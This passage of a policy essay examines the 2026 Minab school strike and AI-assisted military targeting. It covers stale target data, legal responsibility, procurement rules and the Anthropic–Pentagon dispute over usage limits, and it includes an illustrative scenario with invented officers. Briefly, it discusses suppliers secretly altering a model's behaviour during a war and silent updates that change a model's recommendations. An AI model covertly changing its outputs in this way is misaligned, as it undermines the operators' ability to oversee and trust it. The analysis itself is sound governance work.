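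Hegseth's decision to cut staff was less directly connected to the strike, and its effect is less certain. One former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. In The Intercept (2026), Bryant, who lost his post before the war, called the attack a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". These critics have relevant experience, but they also had reason to oppose the cuts before the strike.

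### What the strike means for each view of human authority

The commanders at Minab reportedly knew the intelligence was weak and went ahead. People who think a commander's final decision is enough oversight would expect a good commander to demand better staff work in that situation. They can answer that this was bad command and that the remedy is to hold the commander responsible. That answer would be more convincing if the Pentagon had said who approved the strike and why. EconoTimes reports that retired General David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but even if he is right, that person's involvement didn't protect the school.

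The case better supports people who want real control at the moment of approval. They would expect reviewers with little time and no independent evidence to miss an error in the database. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". Independent evidence would probably have mattered more than extra time, because a reviewer who opened Google Maps could have seen a school there. But no public account gives the time available for this target or describes what the reviewer saw.

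The lifecycle view fits best, since it predicts that control can fail through neglected data, disconnected tools and staffing decisions long before an officer approves anything. An analyst recorded the problem seven years before the strike, and government auditors criticised the database six years before it, so the case for this view doesn't rest on hindsight alone. That matters because almost any accident looks like a lifecycle failure in hindsight, since somebody always made an earlier choice. Even so, the commanders' alleged decision to bypass the warnings came late, so better data upkeep wasn't the only thing that could have saved the school.

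The case gives less support to limits fixed in advance. A rule to attack only military objects would have allowed the strike, because the database listed the school as one. The no-strike list is itself a fixed limit, and it failed because it was out of date. But a rule that blocked any target with a stale-data warning would have stopped the strike, if nobody could waive it for convenience. A rule against daytime strikes near homes might have meant that the building was empty when it was hit, though it would also let some targets escape.

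### Changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have tighter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

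These repairs are sensible and address the actual mistake. But Maven still can't correct the main database. If it flags a school, someone has to change the entry, or the error will remain for anyone who uses a different tool.

The new functions could also make staff less careful. Some people trusted Maven to flag stale records before they had good reason to, and the new functions give them more reason. Central Command should therefore test Maven on known errors, such as old records of buildings that have since become schools or clinics, and measure how many it misses, a figure nobody has published.

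Software won't fill all the gaps in staffing. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Verification is hard without enough people who know how to do it.

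Central Command may have been slow to share what it learned. According to Cohen, investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the command let only a handful of officers see the results. CNN's sources said commanders still attacking Iran could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. Hudson complains that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after such grave harm to civilians.

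### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, an initial damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, CNN's sources said. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had reached the same preliminary conclusion. The Pentagon gave the full investigation to an officer from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. Central Command's head, Admiral Cooper, told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end".

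The next step would normally have been a detailed review of all the intelligence by the Defense Intelligence Agency, but by early July nobody had ordered one. CNN's sources thought senior leaders were trying to limit the damage, partly because an earlier review by the agency had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said instead that the outside investigation replaced that review and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

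In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

The government has not formally accepted responsibility for the Minab strike. Trump first blamed Iran, but in July he told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was the cause. Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

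The report could answer several questions that affect how much blame belongs to the software and how much to the people using it:

- Did Central Command ask for vetting? If it did, the intelligence agencies missed the school as well, and making vetting compulsory would not be enough.
- Did the warnings about old intelligence appear in Maven? If they disappeared when staff transferred the records, the design of the system deserves much more of the blame.
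- Did the final reviewers look beyond Maven? If they usually checked public maps but stopped because they trusted the software, that would be strong evidence of overreliance.
- How many other targets had the same warnings? If there were hundreds, American forces may have hit other civilian buildings by mistake without anyone reporting it.

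## Does a human approval settle who is responsible?

If the Pentagon ever names the officer who approved the strike on the Minab school, that would not fully settle who was responsible, though many people will think it does. The officer may not have known that the building was a school, and the people who neglected the database or cut the staff may never have seen the order.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

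We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning may do things that neither its makers nor its operator could have foreseen, so it would be unfair to blame any of them. He called this problem the "responsibility gap".

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, the commander didn't choose this target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because in a just war somebody must be able to answer for the deaths.

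The usual reply is that a commander who knowingly launches a weapon that sometimes attacks the wrong people is to blame for taking that risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Sparrow thought blaming the commander became less fair as machines chose more for themselves. But people can be to blame for taking a risk even when they don't control how it turns out, as drunk drivers are. They need to know, or be able to find out, roughly how large the risk is, so the reply holds for a commander who has read the test results but not for one whom the supplier deceived. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, which is also true of some accidents that involve no AI.

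A person who approves each strike that software recommends can take the blame for failures they had little control over, so their approval may only seem to close the gap in responsibility. M.C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" with Tim Hwang, explained this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, while in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Brandt has a similar problem, since a score of 94 per cent reflects the software's calculation and he can't tell from it who is in the building this morning.

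Matthias and Sparrow worry that an investigator will find nobody to blame, while Elish worries that the investigator will blame the wrong person. Requiring a signature makes the first outcome less likely but the second more likely, because the log always contains a name. Both can happen in the same case. Brandt may be unfairly blamed for the strike, while nobody is held responsible for the score that caused the building to appear on his screen.

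Khyati Singh makes a legal version of Elish's complaint in Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026). She argues that the law puts the whole burden on the final operator, who becomes legally responsible for results they could not realistically predict or prevent. She describes the pressure on someone like Brandt fairly, but she overstates the law, which doesn't automatically condemn the person who signed.

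### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout the operation. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the country accepts the general duty of precaution as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

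What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer, argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that feasible measures must at least include using reasonably current data when the target is a fixed building that satellites can photograph.

What is feasible also depends on rank. Brandt can't order a new satellite image, but his general can. Commentators Kumar quotes conclude that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command. Brandt may therefore have done everything feasible in his twenty seconds, while the headquarters may have broken the law by giving him so little time.

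Using AI doesn't reduce people's legal duty. Sari and Evans (2026) write in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that people who delegate tasks to machines "do not delegate their duty to respect the law". Some American officials called the Minab school strike a human error, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that human error is hard to separate from the systems that shape the intelligence people see. Calling it a human error makes little difference under Article 57, because people had to verify the target either way.

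States disagree about how demanding the duty is. Australia, France and others interpret it as requiring accurate intelligence about protected places and civilian life before an attack. The US Law of War Manual requires only that people distinguish between targets in good faith, using the information they have at the time. Under the manual, poor military judgement, such as a mistake that kills civilians, isn't a violation by itself. Civilian damage doesn't prove a violation either. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, points out that the destruction of civilian housing by rockets is not always evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

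A signed approval proves that a person with authority decided to attack, and when, but not that anybody verified the target. A full log may even be evidence against the headquarters, since 400 approvals at 20-second intervals are good evidence that nobody verified the targets. A lawyer's signature has the same weakness. Orenstein notes that a legal review based on the old classification of the Minab building would not have found the error.

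### When a mistake becomes a war crime

Failing to take precautions violates the law of war but isn't automatically a war crime. A war crime is a serious violation that a person commits with a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which states of mind are enough.

The stricter standard comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. It generally requires intent and knowledge, which Orenstein takes to exclude even gross negligence. Heller (2014), in *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime*, reached a similar conclusion about the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine. In his view, the separatists did not commit the war crime of attacking civilians if they honestly believed the plane was a military transport, however careless that belief was.

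Other lawyers think recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Kumar notes that the Red Cross also includes recklessness in its account of customary law. But *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions whether this view deserves its wide acceptance. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately.

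Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) raises a serious objection to treating recklessness as intent. Commanders often know that an attack on a lawful target will kill civilians nearby. The law permits such an attack if the expected deaths are not excessive. If recklessness counted as intent, a court could convict those commanders of attacking civilians without asking whether the harm was excessive.

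A court could avoid this by applying recklessness only to whether the target itself was military, which would leave the rules on nearby civilians as they are. Foreseeing that people beside a rocket store will die is different from not caring whether the building is a rocket store.

The officer's signature on the strike approval proves that they meant to hit that building. Liability for a war crime depends on what the officer believed the building was and what risks they knew about. An on-screen warning that the data was old would help a prosecutor, and the absence of one would help the officer. This gives people a reason not to look for warnings, which is one argument for a recklessness standard that also covers deliberate ignorance.

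### Command responsibility

A commander who orders a crime is responsible for the order. Command responsibility is a separate route to conviction, for commanders who failed to deal with other people's crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to show, in outline, that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces;
- those forces committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
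- the commander knew or should have known that they were committing it or were about to;
- the commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, which is the main obstacle to applying it after a mistaken strike. If Brandt honestly mistook a bakery for a rocket store and so committed no crime, there was no crime for his general to prevent. The software can't be the guilty subordinate, because it can't commit a crime. The general might still be guilty of an offence of his own.

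Article 28 holds military commanders to a "should have known" test. Orenstein says it requires a commander to have known of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the statute applies that stricter test to civilian superiors. A general is therefore easier to convict than a defence minister with the same information, though a prosecutor would need an underlying crime in both cases.

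Military writers often use the term "command responsibility" loosely. The Cove, for example, applies it to an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation that they can't fully audit. That commander has to answer to superiors for the decision, but isn't guilty of a crime merely because the software was wrong.

A commander's signature approving an attack proves that the commander knew about it and had authority over it, but not that the attack was a crime or that the commander had reason to think it was.

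### State responsibility

A country is responsible for what its armed forces do, whoever approved the attack. An investigator has to find that a rule was broken, but not that a particular person is guilty. The country must then make full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation and rehabilitation, and must prosecute any war crimes. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. In July 2026 five United Nations experts raised that duty in a letter to Israel, which had launched the war together with the United States. The letter concerned Minab and other attacks, and the UN human rights office published it (OHCHR, 2026).

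A signed approval helps show that an attack was an official act, which is rarely disputed, but not whether the attack was lawful. Enforcing the law is harder than attributing the attack to a state, because a claim usually has to come from another government, and a powerful state can often refuse to let an international court hear it.

### One mistaken strike

Suppose a defence ministry tests its rocket-store software in a dense city and finds that 12 of every 100 proposals are wrong. A senior official accepts the result, although the limit was 5, because the war has started. The general reads the test summary, uses the software in the city anyway, and allows 20 seconds for each proposal. The software proposes 200 buildings, of which about 24 are not rocket stores. Brandt approves one that turns out to be a bakery, and the strike kills nine people.

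Brandt believed the building held rockets, so he is not guilty of a war crime under the intent standard. Recklessness would be hard to prove if nobody had told him the error rate. But if he were American and had not opened the folder when his orders required it, a court martial could convict him of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which covers negligence. Orenstein considers this the most realistic way to hold an individual accountable for Minab. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent, but must tie the failure to one service member with a known duty. It is easier to prove that Brandt skipped a step than that his general set a bad policy, so relying on this offence could make Brandt the crumple zone that Elish describes.

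The case against the general is stronger. The software was probably right about any one building, so the general could honestly believe that each target was military while being practically certain that some on the list were not. It isn't settled whether this kind of statistical knowledge is enough for a war crime. When there is doubt, lawyers presume that a normally civilian building is civilian, but no treaty specifies what percentage counts as doubt. The general also had the time and authority to order new images, so it would be hard to argue that the headquarters took all feasible precautions. That would be easier to argue if rockets were killing people every night and the images would have taken a week.

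The official had the test result, time to think and the power to refuse, and may deserve more moral blame than Brandt. But Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide on an attack, and the official only accepted a tool. Article 92 doesn't apply either, because the official is a civilian. A record of who was responsible for the decision would help an inquiry or a minister who wants to dismiss the official, but it doesn't create a criminal offence.

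The supplier's responsibility depends on what it disclosed. If it gave the ministry the true error rate, it sold an imperfect tool to an informed buyer. An American supplier facing a lawsuit could invoke a defence the Supreme Court recognised in 1988. The defence protects contractors whose equipment met reasonably precise government specifications and who warned of dangers the government didn't know about. If the supplier hid the error rate, it would lose that protection and might face a fraud case. Much of the blame would then shift to the supplier from the general and the official, who relied on a false number.

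The state is responsible if its forces failed to take feasible precautions, even if no court convicts anyone. If the supplier deceived everybody, the state could argue that its forces had done what was feasible with the information they had. In either case, the baker's family's claim doesn't depend on a conviction, but there may be no court that will hear it.

### Legal opinion on Minab

Lawyers who have written about Minab mostly agree that the strike probably broke the law of war. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said in Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) that it "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* also concluded that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone committed a war crime:

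| Analysis | Did the strike break the law of war? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Orenstein, March | Yes, on the facts then known | Probably not |
| Over 100 US-based legal experts, April | Probably | Possibly, if those responsible were reckless |
| Kumar, April | Probably, if early reports were right | Possibly, if those responsible were reckless |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | Yes | "Reasonable grounds" to believe so |

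Orenstein argues that the school was a civilian building and that a sincere but negligent mistake doesn't make attacking it lawful. American lawyers would ask instead whether the attackers had a reasonable, good-faith belief that the building was military. Both approaches may lead to the same result here, because it is hard to call a belief reasonable if a public map could have corrected it.

Orenstein doubts that the attack was a war crime because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known about the school. He wrote before CNN's sources alleged that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If the allegation is true, it makes recklessness much easier to argue, though it still doesn't show that anyone knew this building was a school. He also wants investigators to find out whether anyone reassessed the attack between missiles, since the duty of constant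 care continues after the first missile.

Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, sees Hegseth's cuts to staff who work on civilian harm as possible evidence of a wider pattern of recklessness. The cuts could well have made mistakes more likely, but a prosecutor would still have to connect the cuts to a particular person's state of mind.

The UN mission went furthest, naming a specific war crime, "launching an indiscriminate attack". According to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the mission based this finding on a reckless failure to verify the target. The mission found that an American strike on a sports complex in Lamerd the same day was disproportionate because the weapon scattered fragments over a wide area. It counted at least 178 civilian deaths in the two strikes, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes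 in Iran strikes* (2026).

The mission based its finding on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court would need for a conviction. It had neither American answers to its questions nor the Pentagon's full investigation. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that the mission blamed the United States rather than an individual, and that it can't bring criminal cases.

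Some critics of the American campaign also doubt the mission's legal argument. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects that argument, although it calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and states that the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually describes an attack that isn't aimed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town, whereas the missiles at Minab hit a building that someone had chosen. The mission's defenders could say that people who don't check what a building is aren't really aiming at a military target. But Additional Protocol I makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach, its most serious category, only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian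 harm, and someone who thought the school was part of a naval base didn't know that. The mission's conclusion therefore depends on a broader rule of customary law under which recklessness is enough, and lawyers still dispute that rule.

In November the legal site Just Security published a two-part analysis by Amann and Dannenbaum (2026). *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* examines whether the strike broke the law of war, and *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* examines American accountability. Separating the two questions helps because the school's status is well documented, while anyone's guilt depends on what that person knew. Trumbull (2026) warns in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is badly suited to giving the public quick legal clarity after an attack kills civilians. The delay at Minab is partly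 the Pentagon's choice, since it has the evidence about who saw which warnings.

### Harm without a crime

American investigators have often ended a case once they decided that nobody meant to kill civilians. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It said this was not a war crime, because the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Kumar describes the disciplinary measures as minimal.

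Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, argue that these mistakes often have predictable, systemic causes. They discuss both legal responsibility for recklessness and reforms to the system. More criminal liability would give commanders a stronger reason to check, but it could also make people hide errors that investigators need to know about. An armed force would therefore need to protect honest reports of ordinary mistakes while still prosecuting recklessness.

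The American military sometimes makes *ex gratia* payments to victims' families, without admitting wrongdoing. These payments can be quick because nobody has to prove a violation. But the military decides whom to pay and how much, and it can refuse, as it refused Barakat, the Syrian farm worker who lost an arm. American law on foreign claims generally excludes damage from combat, so an appeal to the courts is unlikely to help. Some families also want an admission of what happened, which these payments are designed to avoid.

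Rebecca Crootof proposes a more ambitious remedy. In 2016 she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons cause, even if no person acted with a guilty mind. In *War Torts* (2022) she extended the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict more generally, whether the attack was lawful or not. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. A state would pay for the harm its attacks cause, much as a company that uses explosives may have to pay for an accident even if it was not careless. The baker's family would have to prove who destroyed the bakery, but would not have to prove what Brandt was thinking.

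Crootof also wants the cost of compensation to change how armed forces behave. Suppose a better test costs $2 million and would prevent four wrongful strikes. If the state had to pay $1 million for each strike, the test would save it $2 million overall. At present, the test looks like only an expense and a delay.

There are several objections to making states pay for civilian harm. A rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, though without them it would often kill civilians and pay nothing. An enemy might place rockets beside more homes to increase what the attacker owes. In a city where several armies are fighting, it may be impossible to tell whose shell destroyed a house. If the treasury pays, the headquarters that allowed 20 seconds per target may not notice the cost, so the defence ministry would have to charge it to the responsible command's budget. The largest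 obstacle is political, because the states that carry out the most strikes would pay the most and so have the least reason to agree.

Compensation also can't replace punishment for someone who knowingly took an outrageous risk. A state could pay the baker's family and still prosecute the general, just as a driver's insurer can pay for a crash while the driver stands trial.

### Duties for governments and suppliers

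Sari and Evans look at what should happen before anyone is harmed. A 2024 United Nations resolution, which 159 states supported and two opposed, affirms that international law applies throughout the life of military AI. Yet suppliers have no duty under the law of armed conflict to make their products comply with it. A company can therefore spend years on a tool that the government can't lawfully use. The government must then pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law.

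Sari and Evans blame the British defence ministry for much of this. Its main directive on AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and its passages on checking AI systems don't mention legal requirements. They want the ministry to work out exactly what the law demands, give suppliers detailed expectations and talk to them early in development. For the rocket-store software, the ministry might require the screen to show when somebody last verified each building.

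Many legal duties, however, depend on circumstances. A supplier can build a screen that shows the date of each image, but it can't know whether there will be time to order a new one on the night of an attack. Detailed requirements may also burden small companies, and a supplier that meets them all can say that it did what the customer asked. That would be a fair defence if the ministry forgot to ask for the date, and the ministry would then have to explain the omission.

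## Who has the power to refuse, change or stop a system?

If a ministry forgets to ask for a screen that shows the date of each image, someone in government should notice before the software reaches Brandt's desk. Buyers, lawyers, testers, inspectors and legislators all get a chance to object, but far fewer can stop the software, and some can lose their jobs or budgets if they annoy the officials they are supposed to check.

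### Buying the software

The Pentagon buys much of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which it designed to be faster than its older procedures. In the planning phase, a team writes strategies for testing, security, data and support. An official called the decision authority must then approve or refuse the move to the execution phase, in which the team builds and releases the software in short cycles.

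Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined what the rules tell that official and the team to look for. Real programmes are hard to study from outside, so they invented two. One is a targeting tool that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person. The other is an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase on paper and rated the rules on five concerns. "Explicit" meant that the rules gave a direct instruction, "partial" that they were relevant but too vague to follow consistently, and "absent" that they offered nothing useful. For the targeting tool, the ratings were:

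| Concern | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI methods are in separate guidance that a team may overlook |
| Data | Partial | Required records of where training data came from and how well people labelled it |
| Security and tracing | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Upkeep | Partial | The drop in performance that should trigger retraining or a new approval |
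| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or a check before the execution phase |

The Pentagon has published many principles about human oversight, but the team doesn't have to write an oversight plan, and the pathway has no fixed check before the execution phase that a person can actually override the tool. The decision authority could therefore follow every rule of the pathway and still approve a tool whose reject button, like Brandt's, sends the proposal to another desk.

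The "partial" rating may be too high. Lugo and Davis rated all the policies together, and the pathway's own instruction would probably have scored lower by itself.

The flight planner had fewer problems because a person can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather, whereas nobody at a headquarters can recalculate the chance that a warehouse holds rockets. Lugo and Davis also worry that teams will treat a retrained model as a routine update. Teams could then release version 2 of the rocket-store software, with its higher share of wrong proposals, as if it were a minor fix.

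The study has two main limits. One analyst, with experience of defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second expert would agree. The study also covers written rules, not what programme offices do. A careful office may well test human oversight without being told to, but the missing check matters most in offices that are careless or in a hurry.

Lugo and Davis propose a separate route for AI within the pathway that would have to include human oversight. This would help only if the decision authority had to refuse a system when the evidence was missing. Results from a test with planted errors, like the one described earlier, would be useful evidence.

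### Weapons reviews

Lawyers can object to a weapon during its legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't specify who does the review or what evidence they need, and it doesn't require the state to publish the result. A government can let its lawyers block a purchase or only advise on it.

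Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets. On a narrow reading, it does not, because a "means of warfare" is something that forces use to attack. On a broader reading, it does, because software that influences which buildings a force destroys is part of its method of warfare. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since otherwise a government would review a missile but not the program that recommended its target. But the broader reading needs a limit, or the duty would extend even to weather-forecasting software. Limiting it to software that proposes targets, estimates civilian harm or matches weapons to targets would be sensible.

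Updates raise a similar problem. A change that gives a weapon a new function should lead to a new review, while a minor repair should not. Version 2 of the rocket-store software falls between these two cases because it does the same job as version 1 but is wrong 10 times in 100 instead of 4. The lawyers could settle this in advance by stating the error rate they relied on and requiring a new review if testers find a higher one.

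Even a careful review would probably not block either version. The lawyers mainly ask whether the law prohibits the tool itself, and a force can lawfully use a tool that is sometimes wrong if people check its proposals. The lawyers can usefully attach conditions, such as no use in dense cities and at least ten minutes per proposal. Brandt's general has to follow those conditions only if somebody writes them into the order that fields the tool.

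### British and Australian policy

The British defence ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, makes it easier to identify who should have objected. Each main part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and riskier projects need approval at a more senior level. Ministry staff must follow these rules, but no outside regulator enforces them.

Australia's defence department adopted its own AI policy in March 2026. In both countries, departmental policy has the weakness that the people who must follow it report to superiors who can rewrite it.

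As with the test director, a named officer's independence matters as much as their rank. It would help if the officer reported to someone outside the programme and if anyone who overruled them had to give their reasons in writing and sign them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also say no. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. Hegseth wanted the company to accept all lawful uses. The dispute developed quickly:

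| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February to 3 March | President Trump and Hegseth label the company a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Claude within 180 days |
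| 26 March | A California judge temporarily blocks one version of the label |
| April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to pause the other |
| 28 August | The California judge rules the first version unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second by two votes to one |

The government also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these measures and calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

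The two courts could reach opposite results because the government had used two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that after the September ruling the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

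In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) see the dispute as being over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on machines in war. The government says elected leaders and the military do. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said command authority lies with the president and the department, "not with a technology company", according to heise's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon*. The majority of the court in Washington accepted the narrower argument that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. When the same court refused to pause the label in April, it weighed a company's financial loss against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

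Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells. Its lawyer said the Pentagon could have declined to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also says the government punished it for disagreeing. Rita Lin, the California judge, agreed, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which doesn't fit a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

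Crootof adds an argument about expertise. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Contractors normally have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, so she thinks a public warning from one should be believed.

The courts ruled only on what two procurement laws allow and did not decide who should set the limits. Each side is right about a different kind of refusal. A supplier is unelected, and if it secretly changed a model during a war, it could get soldiers killed. A restriction written into a contract is much less dangerous, because the buyer can read it and choose another supplier. The Pentagon did so by signing a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A Pentagon official also said in a sworn declaration that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed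 to work in Maven during the Iran war.

A company's refusal also gives civilians little protection, because a military can easily find another supplier. Crootof argues that the public shouldn't rely on companies to protect civilians at all. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have applied to Brandt's decision, because software that proposes a warehouse as a target for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon.

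### Being able to replace the model

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, draw a lesson for buyers from the dispute. They argue that a state should be able to replace any commercial model and should set the boundaries of its own decisions. A supplier can influence those decisions without giving a single order:

- It can build refusals into the model.
- An update can change what the model recommends.
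- The threat of withdrawing the service gives it bargaining power.
- It may be the only one who can find out why the model gave a particular answer.
- Staff may gradually adjust their own habits to what the model does well.

Suppose a supplier updates its model to be more cautious about built-up areas, and warehouses in towns stop appearing on Adler's screen. She might welcome the change if she knew about it, but otherwise she may conclude that the towns contain no rockets.

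Wei and Shu propose putting a layer of government software between the supplier's model and the officer. The model analyses the data, while the government's layer selects which model to use, applies the limits, records what happened and sends uncertain cases to a more senior person. The government also decides when to install a new version and can go back to the old one. A buyer can test such a design by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

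Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they don't disclose the inner workings of the design they are promoting, so it's hard to judge how well it would work. Replacing a model also means testing again from the start, because the new model makes different mistakes. The Pentagon's order allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that a quick replacement would have been difficult.

Inspecting a supplier's product can also be hard. The Brennan Center points out that the military can't easily examine proprietary targeting software for hidden biases. In 2025 the Army called a communications system from Palantir and Anduril a "black box" because nobody could tell whether unauthorised users had got in. The Army has apparently reduced that problem since.

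A state that sets its own limits on military AI can still set bad ones. The ability to switch models matters for civilians mainly because it lets a military stop using faulty software immediately. A general with no tested alternative will be tempted to leave it running.

### Staff who protect civilians

The Pentagon's civilian harm programme gave some staff the job of thinking about the people near a target. It began publicly in August 2022 with an action plan that directed forces to use AI to reduce the danger to civilians. The department then issued a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up new offices, according to Crootof.

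The programme covered the whole course of an operation. Beforehand, staff would help commanders learn where civilians lived and what they depended on. Staff would then identify the risks and suggest ways to reduce them. Afterwards, they would assess reports of harm, respond to them and use the lessons in later operations.

These staff advised commanders but had no veto. They could tell Adler that the warehouse shared a wall with a clinic, but only Adler could remove the warehouse from the list. Their advice was still valuable because it could draw on information that the targeting software didn't use.

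Hegseth cut most of these posts before the Minab strike without repealing anything. The programme's legal and policy framework remains in place on paper, according to Just Security. Congress has more say over the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires. The administration wanted to close it but needed Congress to change the law, an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). But a law that requires an office doesn't guarantee that anyone works there. Congress could protect the center better by also setting a minimum number of staff and requiring a public report if staffing falls below that number.

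### Testers and inspectors

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it didn't trust the people who build weapons to judge them. The department can't start full production of a major weapon until the test director has reported on it, but it may go ahead even if the report is damning. In 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half.

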